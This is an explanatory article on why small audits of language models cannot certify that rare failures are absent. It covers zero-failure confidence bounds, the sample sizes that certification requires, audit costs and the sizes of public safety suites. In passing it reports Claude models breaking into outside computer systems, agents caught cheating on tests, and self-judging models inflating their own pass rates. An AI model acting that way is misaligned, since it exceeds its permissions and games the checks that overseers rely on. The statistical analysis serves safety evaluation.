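# Why small audits cannot certify the absence of rare model failures

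## What an audit measures and what certifying would require

A language model can fail in serious but rare ways. For example, it may answer thousands of medical questions well and then recommend a dangerous dose. Developers and outside examiners look for such failures with audits, in which people or an automatic grader mark each output in a sample as a failure or a non-failure. Reliability engineers and medical statisticians met the same problem long ago, with components that never broke in testing and drugs that harmed nobody in a small trial. Their arithmetic applies almost unchanged to language models, and it limits what a small audit can show about a rare failure.

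Suppose a company retrains a model on the model's own outputs over several rounds. After each round, reviewers read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no failures. If the model had a defect that caused a failure once in 10,000 uses on average, the reviewers would still have about a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of finding none in each sample. A model without the defect would always pass, so a pass is only weak evidence that the defect is absent.

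By the rule of three, a standard approximation, 300 clean answers put the failure rate below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. That limit is a hundred times the rate at issue, 1 in 10,000. Somewhat larger samples change little. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that a model with that failure rate would still show no failures 94.9% of the time on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench.

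### The failure rate and the trials behind it

The failure rate, *p*, is the probability that the model fails in one use, on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For a claim about the real world, that distribution should be the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the model receives in actual use. Both the input and the model's answer vary by chance. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can fail on a question it handled well before.

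*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) scores each output 1 if it shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. An audit of *n* answers is then a series of *n* yes-or-no trials. If every trial has the same failure rate *p*, and the result of one does not change the odds of another, the probability that the audit finds no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Three hundred separate draws from a large body of real use would roughly meet these conditions, but three hundred rewordings of one question would not.

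Kaur points out that *p* depends on the model, how the examiners prompt it, how they score its answers and what they count as a trial. A stricter grader produces a higher failure rate from identical answers. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, four of them drew a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published figures therefore give a failure rate that counts each prompt as a trial. Kaur notes that nobody can use them to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

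The 300-answer case is also easier than many audits because its reviewers sample answers from real use. Many audits use prepared test questions instead, which requires assuming that the model behaves no worse in deployment than on the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transport assumption and states that the audit does not test it.

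### Why the human sample is small

A self-training loop is a series of rounds in which a model trains on data that it or an earlier version produced. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes the plain form, in which the current model answers every question in a pool and those answers become the training data for the next round. Many loops add a filter. In one set-up that *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined, the model answered each mathematics problem eight times and trained only on the answers that agreed with its own majority. The loop ran for three rounds of 256 problems each.

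Developers build such loops because human judgement is expensive. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes the cost of human supervision for training at scale as prohibitive, and says reliable reference answers become harder to obtain as models catch up with specialists. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 a judgement and $50,000 per iteration, which implies 10,000 judgements per iteration. At that price, the 300 answers cost $1,500 a round. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. Audits often need specialists, however, since expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026).

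Letting a model grade its own answers reduces the work of an audit, but training the model on those grades can make them less reliable. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without seeing the answer key, and train on the verdicts. For the main model tested, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct according to the key stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 9 to 13 percentage points.

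A similar drift occurs with other training methods. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a run that used the model's majority vote as the reward. Within about 260 training steps, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the reward itself kept rising.

So a developer has good reason to keep some human checking outside the self-training loop. Gupta and Joshi found that sparse outside verification recovers most of the accuracy that self-generated rewards lose. But that accuracy is an average, and rare failures are much harder to detect. If the share of correct answers fell from 80% to 48%, reviewers would notice at once in a sample of 300 answers. They would almost certainly miss a new failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and self-training tends to lose rare cases first. Each round also produces a different model, so applying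 a clean audit from round three to round four requires assuming that the extra training did no harm.

### Finding, estimating and certifying

People who say an audit "found no problems" may be referring to any of three tasks, which require very different amounts of evidence.

A single genuine failure shows that the failure rate is above zero, whatever the sample size and even if the reviewer searched where failures were most likely. But finding one can take a lot of reading. If 1 in 10,000 answers is a failure, a reviewer reading answers at random will need to read 10,000 on average to find the first. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. Its pre-release auditing had not warned of misbehaviour that severe.

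Estimating the failure rate requires observing many failures. The 300-answer audit can only give an estimate of zero, 1 in 300, 2 in 300, and so on. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the smallest estimate above zero is about 33 times the true rate.

For comparison, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found signs that the user had actually taken on a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because that percentage represents roughly 700 conversations. It covers only sampling error, and the grader's mistakes can matter more when events are rare. If real failures occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand will report about ten false failures for every real one.

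Certifying a model means showing, at a stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a stated limit. The examiners must set both the limit and the confidence before they look at the answers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tasks with several steps, but their definition of a valid procedure also fits single-step tasks. A procedure is valid if, for every model whose risk exceeds the limit, the chance of certifying that model is at most a chosen figure, such as 5%. If there is too little evidence to certify a model, the procedure may leave the matter unresolved.

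An unsafe model is most likely to pass an audit when its failure rate is barely above the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 answers and the audit checks 300 answers, such a model passes 97% of the time, while a 95% certificate requires that it pass at most 5% of the time. A clean result therefore doesn't establish whether the model's failure rate is below the limit. The same audit would be large enough for a limit of 1 in 100, which requires 299 clean answers according to Kaur.

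Comparing two models is a separate task that usually needs more data. Suppose one model fails on one prompt in 100 and another fails half as often. By Kaur's calculation, an examiner needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers in the loop can therefore learn little about whether the latest round made the model slightly worse, even for fairly common failures.

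No finite clean sample proves that the failure rate is zero, because a model that fails rarely enough will still probably pass. For example, a model that fails once in every 100*n* uses passes an audit of *n* answers 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues found the same problem when measuring rare successes. They gave an untrained model 128 attempts at each of a set of competition problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they repeated the test without changing the model, it solved seven of the 25, once each. Anyone who had concluded from the first test that the model could not solve those problems would have wrongly credited it with seven new abilities. Xu and colleagues therefore write that the model did not reach a problem in a given number of attempts, rather than calling the problem unsolvable.

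Even 1.5 million conversations do not settle whether a rare failure is absent. Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but they warn that this does not mean there were none. Their reason concerns measurement more than sample size, since people who come to regret a decision may never return to the chat to say so.

### From a rate to a number of failures

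At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures daily, or one every 14 minutes. The reviewers' 300 answers amount to 26 seconds of use at that volume.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 answers are all clean | Average failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |
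| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 1 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the case in the last row to argue that even very rare harm will occur in deployment. With an average of one failure a day, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% on any particular day, and at least one is practically certain over a month.

A million uses is also a small number for a popular system. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 100,000 failures daily. Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of the conversations in their sample had a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. They estimate that this rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot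 with 100 million daily conversations.

The tolerable failure rate depends on the expected harm per day, which is the number of uses times the failure rate times the harm per failure. A hundred bad replies a day to people in a mental health crisis are much worse than a hundred misspelt names, and such people do write to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model mishandled a tenth of these inputs, the failure rate would be 1 in 100,000, which would still mean ten such failures a day at a million messages a day. By contrast, an office tool with 200 uses a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 fails about once in 50 days, and the error may do little harm if a colleague catches it.

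For some harms, a single failure could be catastrophic, so the developer wants a low probability of any failure rather than a low average. To keep that probability below 1% over a million uses, the failure rate can be no higher than about 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times lower than the rate the reviewers could not certify.

Decision-makers should also ask for stronger evidence when failures are more severe. Kaur considers a regulator who counts releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. That regulator should require evidence that shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails once in 10,000 times and a safe one fails half as often, this takes 92,097 clean answers. The reviewers' 300 clean answers shift the odds by about 1.5%.

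## What zero failures in a sample prove

A model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of giving *n* clean answers in an audit, and this chance shrinks as *p* grows. For 300 answers, the chance is 50% if the model fails once in 433 uses, about 5% if it fails once in 100, and 0.2% if it fails once in 50. Examiners who see 300 clean answers can therefore reject the higher failure rates, because models with those rates would rarely produce that result. By convention, they reject every rate at which a clean audit had less than a 5% chance, which puts the limit at about 1 in 100.

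### Deriving the rule of three

The upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean audit is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 300 answers, 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> is 0.99006, so the bound is 0.994%.

Taking logarithms gives a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. The first equation becomes *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 2.996/*n*, which rounds to 3/*n*. Both approximations raise the result, so 3/*n* is always slightly above the exact bound, which makes it a cautious estimate.

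The same steps work for other confidence levels. If the examiners are willing for the bound to fall below the true rate in a share α of audits, the bound is about ln(1/α)/*n*. The multiplier is 2.3 for 90% confidence, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. With 300 clean answers, the bounds are about 0.8%, 1% and 1.5%. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the bound by only about half, but lowering the bound tenfold at a given confidence level takes ten times as many answers.

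| Clean answers (*n*) | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three (3/*n*) | Exact bound, as a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,002 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,015 |

So the 300-answer audit rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but is consistent with any rate below the bound, including 1 in 10,000.

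No formula can give a tighter bound at the same confidence without more answers or an assumption from outside the sample. Suppose a method reported a 95% confidence bound of 0.5% after 300 answers with no failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.6% would pass the audit 16% of the time, and the reported bound would be too low each time. The method would therefore be wrong in at least 16% of audits of that model, more than its stated error rate of 5%. The same argument rules out any bound lower than 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> after *n* answers with no failures.

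### Origins in medicine

The rule became widely known through *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis. They repeat some of the 1983 paper's examples of records with no failures, such as a surgeon who has never had a complication, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline without a fatality.

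For example, radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had the reaction. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer because, by the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time.

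Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole operations spread. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, noted that surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their own series of patients. None of the well-known reports they collected on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that cost the patient a limb or their life. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for a series of about 750 patients to 12 in 100 for a series of about 25. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that calling keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis was premature, or even irresponsible, if the claim rested on a single study.

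The exact bound predates the rule of three. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published a confidence interval that works for any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer equals a chosen small value. With zero failures and a probability of 5%, this gives the equation solved above. According to Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), the Clopper-Pearson interval is by far the most widely used exact method, and some regulators insist on exact methods.

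Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their version is two-sided, so it sets both a lower and an upper limit and splits the allowed error equally between them. After zero failures, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3.7/*n*. For 300 harmless answers, that limit is 1.22%, compared with 0.994% for the one-sided bound. Both figures are correct, but an examiner who wants to certify a model only needs to know whether the failure rate is too high, so the one-sided bound is enough.

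Examiners must choose between the two versions before they see the results. If they planned a two-sided interval but switched to the smaller one-sided limit whenever they found no failures, their intervals would miss the true failure rate in more than 5% of audits for some failure rates. StatPages removed an adjustment of this kind from its online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, in 2007 because it broke the 95% guarantee.

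The approximation 3/*n* is less accurate in very small samples. In *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997), Jovanovic and Levy proposed alternatives, including 3/(*n* + 1), which comes from a Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. For 20 clean trials, the exact bound is 13.9%, while 3/*n* gives 15% and 3/(*n* + 1) gives 14.3%. In a 2002 letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne calculated that 3/*n* is at least 20% too high below nine trials but only about 2% too high at 80. He suggested 3/(*n* + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upwards. For an audit of 300 answers, these refinements make almost no difference.

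Browne made a far more important error in his letter, giving the exact bound as 1 − 0.95<sup>1/*n*</sup> instead of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Winkler and colleagues corrected him in their reply. With the wrong formula, 300 answers without a failure would appear to certify a failure rate below 1 in 5,800, a limit 58 times too low.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method works over many audits. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the standard definition in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*: if examiners repeatedly drew new samples, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The model's failure rate stays fixed, and chance affects only which answers land in the sample. Before an audit, the examiners know that their method has at most a 5% chance of producing a bound below the true rate. Once they have the bound, they cannot tell whether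 it is above or below the true rate.

The probability that this particular model's failure rate lies below the bound depends partly on how many bad models there were to begin with. People often read the 95% as this probability, which Bowyer and colleagues call a misinterpretation.

Suppose 1,000 models go through the 300-answer audit. Of these, 900 are bad models that fail once in 100 uses, just above the bound, and 100 are good models that fail once in 10,000. About 44 bad models and 97 good ones pass. About 31% of the models that pass therefore have a failure rate above the bound, even though only 5% of the bad models passed, as designed. With 100 bad models and 900 good ones, that share would be about 0.6%. A clean audit doesn't show which case applies. To estimate the probability that a particular model's failure rate is above the bound, the examiners need other evidence, which a Bayesian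 analysis would include as a prior.

The bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. At a million uses a day, 300 clean answers are compatible with anywhere from zero to almost 10,000 failures a day. Examiners also cannot rank models by their bounds when the samples differ in size. A model with 100 clean answers has a bound of 3% and a model with 300 has a bound of 1%, but only because the second model was checked more. Eypasch and colleagues gave surgeons the same warning about small series of operations.

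Combining bounds from the rule of three also makes the result even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions. Suppose reviewers find no dangerous doses and no leaks of private data in the same 300 answers. The rule gives a bound of 1% for each type of failure, and adding the two gives 2%. But applying the rule once to both types together gives a bound of 1%, because none of the 300 answers contained either failure.

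### Why the usual error bars vanish

Error bars in language-model evaluations usually come from a different calculation, the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows. If *p̂* is the share of failures in the sample, the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

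With no failures, *p̂* is zero, and so is the expression under the square root. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 0 whatever the sample size, so even three answers without a failure would appear to prove that the model never fails. This happens because the formula estimates variability from the sample, and a sample without failures shows none.

Medical researchers knew of the problem long before language models. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency-medicine journal, states that the common approximate methods for calculating confidence intervals cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events, and that such studies often reported no interval.

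If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, 97% of 300-answer audits contain no failures and give an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 3% of audits.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That shortfall looks mild because the simulated models' true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so few were close to either end. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

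Even that threshold is far too low for rare failures. The approximation needs a reasonable number of failures in the sample, and a larger sample helps only if it contains more of them. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an audit of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the 95% interval misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

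Several papers also reject the normal approximation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) found that the approximation's 95% intervals consistently contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while Clopper-Pearson intervals almost always contained it more than 95% of the time. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recommend the Wilson interval for evaluating AI agents that operate computers, where examiners may have only a few attempts per task. The Wilson interval calculates the variability at each candidate failure rate instead of at the observed one, so it keeps a sensible width when the sample contains no failures.

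In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used Wilson intervals when they checked whether AI agents had cheated on tests the agents passed. On one set of 295 tasks, they found no confirmed cases of cheating by Claude Opus 4.8. The normal approximation would have put the cheating rate at exactly zero, but the Wilson interval extended to 1.29%.

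Researchers agree less on which replacement to use. Bowyer and colleagues favour Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether a client should accept automated control software from a vendor. It uses Clopper-Pearson intervals because their guarantee holds for every sample size and every failure rate.

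GS and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is certification. After zero failures in *n* answers, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is only about 2.7/*n*, or 0.89% for 300 answers. A model with a failure rate just above 0.89% would pass nearly 7% of the time. That error hardly matters when comparing benchmark scores, but it exceeds the 5% that a 95% certificate allows.

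### When one or two failures appear

The Clopper-Pearson method also covers audits that find a few failures. After one failure, the examiners look for the rate at which a sample would contain either no failures or one with a total probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05

If a large sample of size *n* contains one failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*. With two failures, the equation for the bound gains a term for samples with exactly two, and the bound rises to about 6.3/*n*. For *k* failures, GS and colleagues give the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which most statistical software can compute.

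| Failures in 300 answers | Observed rate | Multiplier | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 4.7 | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 6.3 | 2.08% |

The first failure raises the observed rate from zero to 1 in 300, but it raises the bound by only a little over half. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook uses a Bayesian method and gets almost the same upper limit relative to sample size. He imagines someone who has looked at 100,000 dogs and found one with two tails. His 95% interval for the share of two-tailed dogs runs from about 1 in a million to 47 in a million. If every dog had had one tail, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 30 in a million.

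Luo and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 on the same 295 tasks. They confirmed no cheating by Opus 4.8 and one case by Fable 5.1, which put the upper limits on the cheating rate at 1.29% and 1.89%. These limits are higher than the multipliers 3.0 and 4.7 would give because the intervals are two-sided. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so one case in 295 does not show that the newer model, Fable 5.1, is more prone to cheating.

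Even a single failure can be strong evidence that a model fails more often than a strict limit allows. If a model failed once in 10,000 uses, only 3% of 300-answer audits would find any failures, and about one audit in 2,300 would find two or more. Reviewers who find two failures in 300 answers can be nearly certain that the model fails more often than once in 10,000 uses.

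## How many samples a failure rate of one in ten thousand requires

Examiners can also start from the highest failure rate they will accept and calculate how many answers, all without failures, they need to certify that the model is within that limit. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 answers, at 95% confidence, they need 29,956, about a hundred times as many as the reviewers of the self-training loop read after each round. Reliability engineers call a test planned this way a demonstration test. They fix the sample size and the number of failures allowed before the test starts, then accept or reject the product based on the result.

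### The success-run formula

Engineers usually state a requirement as a reliability, *R*, the probability that a single trial succeeds, so *R* = 1 − *p*. The chance of *n* clean trials is then *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *R* is the lowest reliability the engineers will accept, they set that chance at 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence. This gives the success-run formula, which Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied to self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND in 2016:

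*C* = 1 − *R*<sup>*n*</sup>

Moving the terms around and taking logarithms gives the number of clean trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000, the reliability *R* is 0.9999. At 95% confidence, the required number of failure-free samples is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or −2.99573 / −0.000100005. This is about 29,955.8, which rounds up to 29,956. The rule of three approximates the same equation and gives 30,000.

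| Limit on the failure rate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The formula also gives the confidence that an existing audit supports, if *n* is fixed instead. For 300 clean answers, the confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 is 3%. For 10,000 clean answers it is only 63%, because a model that fails at exactly that rate would still give 10,000 clean answers in a row more than a third of the time.

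The right confidence level is a matter of judgement. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are common but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, the examiners would need only 6,932 clean answers, but a model with a failure rate just above the limit would pass about half the time. That may be tolerable for a part that other tests will also cover, but it is hard to defend when the audit is the only check between a retrained model and its users.

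GS and colleagues propose such a plan for control software from outside vendors, with a much looser limit. In their example, the maximum failure probability is 5% and the confidence is 90%, so the formula requires 45 clean runs in a simulator. At the same confidence, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 23,025. They also count a run as a failure if the software doesn't complete its task, since it could otherwise avoid every safety violation by stopping early. Examiners of language models need a similar rule, or they could certify a model as safe because it refused every request.

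### Passing bad models and rejecting good ones

A plan can pass a model whose failure rate is above the limit, or reject one whose rate is well below it. Engineers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Butler and Finelli use these terms in their NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

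The success-run formula controls only the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a model that fails too often. In an audit of 29,956 answers with no failures permitted, a model that fails once in 10,000 uses passes 5% of the time, as planned. But a model that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 uses passes only 74% of the time.

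All these figures can be found with a shortcut. If a model's failure rate is a fraction *f* of the limit, its chance of a clean audit is very close to 0.05<sup>*f*</sup>. For a model with a tenth of the permitted failure rate, that is 0.05<sup>0.1</sup>, or 74%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model's failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit, which here means no more than one failure in about 284,000 uses. The shortcut works for any limit, so a developer who wants to reliably pass a zero-failure test at 95% confidence always needs a model with a failure rate far below the limit.

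A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the model is bad, and it can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that a wrong conclusion that self-driving cars are no safer than human drivers could delay their adoption and prolong the risks of human driving. A developer whose sound model fails a strict audit has a similar complaint, and will be tempted to explain the failure away.

Engineers reduce the producer's risk by permitting a few failures in a larger sample. They choose a sample size at which a product exactly at the limit would stay within the permitted number of failures only 5% of the time. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, permitting one failure takes about 47,400 answers, and permitting two takes about 63,000. A model at the limit has the same chance of passing under each plan in the table below, but a model with a lower failure rate is more likely to pass under the larger plans.

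| Failures permitted | Answers needed | Passes if it fails 1 in 20,000 | Passes if it fails 1 in 50,000 | Passes if it fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 12 | about 194,000 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Permitting one failure instead of none is worthwhile for a developer whose model's failure rate is a tenth of the limit. It adds 58% to the sample but cuts the risk of rejecting the model from 26% to 8%. A developer whose model's failure rate is half the limit needs a far larger sample. Giving that model at least an 80% chance of passing means permitting 12 failures in about 194,000 answers, six and a half times the sample needed when no failures are permitted.

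Butler and Finelli show the same tradeoff in tests where engineers run a system until it has failed a set number of times, and reject it if the failures came too soon. They compare a good system with a bad one that fails ten times as often, and hold the risk of rejecting the good system at 5%. If the test ends at the first failure, it accepts the bad system more than half the time. If it ends at the third, it accepts the bad system about 2% of the time. When a test records hardly any failures, engineers can reduce the risk of accepting a bad system only by raising the risk of rejecting a good one.

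The examiners must also keep to the sample size they planned. Suppose they set out to read 29,956 answers, find one failure, and decide to go on to 47,400 because a sample of that size permits one failure. A model with a true failure rate of exactly one in ten thousand now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to about 7.6%. Retesting can raise it much further. If a developer retrains a rejected model without changing its failure rate and tests it afresh each time, such a model has a better-than-even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Attempts accumulate easily in a self-training loop, because each round produces a new candidate. Readers of a certificate should therefore ask how many audits came before it.

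### What the reading would cost

Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to read a question and its answer and record a verdict. The 300-answer audit then takes 10 hours, and the 29,956-answer audit takes almost 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work for one person. Permitting one failure raises this to about 1,580 hours, and permitting two raises it to about 2,100. The plan with 12 permitted failures would take more than three working years.

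Two minutes is probably too short for answers that need checking against a medical reference. At ten minutes each, the clean plan takes about 5,000 hours. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives a cost of $5 per judgement, which would bring the plan to about $150,000. If an oncologist paid $500 an hour had to do every two-minute reading, it would cost about $500,000.

A well-funded company could pay this once, but in a self-training loop it would have to pay after every round, because the certificate covers only the model that the reviewers tested. Ten rounds at two minutes an answer would take about 10,000 hours and $1.5 million at the lower price. Even if the model were exactly at the limit, the reviewers would expect to find only three failures in 25 weeks of work.

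A model used a million times a day produces 29,956 answers in 43 minutes, so collecting enough answers is easy. An automatic grader could check them quickly, and if it wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, people would have only about 30 false alarms to review, an hour's work. Developers rely on such graders because they save so much labour. But people would never look at the answers that the grader passed, so the certificate would cover only the kinds of failure that the grader can detect.

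### How large public safety suites are

Most published safety results come from far smaller samples. Kaur compared eight public test suites, ranging from 250 prompts to 2,100 questions, and calculated the probability of false certification at various sample sizes. The table applies the same formula, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to five of the suites.

| Suite | Items | Passes if it fails 1 in 100 | Passes if it fails 1 in 1,000 | Passes if it fails 1 in 10,000 | 95% bound after a clean run |
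|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1 in 84 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 1 in 105 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 1 in 134 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 1 in 174 |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 1 in 701 |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 items that a 95% certificate requires for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. None of the suites is large enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 passes even the largest suite about four times in five, and that suite would have to be 14 times as large to support a 95% certificate.

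Running all five suites in the table would still not provide enough samples. Together they contain 3,583 items, and a model that failed once in 10,000 items would have about a 70% chance of passing them all. Combining the suites would also make little sense, because they measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, which test whether a model refuses too readily. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score shows what a model selects from a list but is little evidence of what it would write to a user. Kaur's calculation uses only the size of each suite and an assumed failure rate, and does not rank the suites by quality.

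Kaur also calculated how often a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass larger audits. It passes 60.7% of the time with 5,000 prompts, 36.8% with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative ceiling on what an examiner can run. Testing for a limit of 1 in 10,000 fits under that ceiling, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs about three times as many trials as the ceiling allows. For failures that rare, Kaur says developers should state openly that clean test results cannot certify the model, and name the other evidence they are relying on.

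A more modest reform would require no extra testing. A developer whose model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench could report with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such prompts is below 1 in 174, instead of reporting only that the test found no harmful answers. Readers concerned about failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then see that the test was too small to rule them out.

### One failure in a billion hours

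A limit of 1 in 10,000 is lenient by the standards of aviation. Butler and Finelli studied software for aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems on which lives depend. Their designers have traditionally required a failure probability between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> for a mission of one to ten hours.

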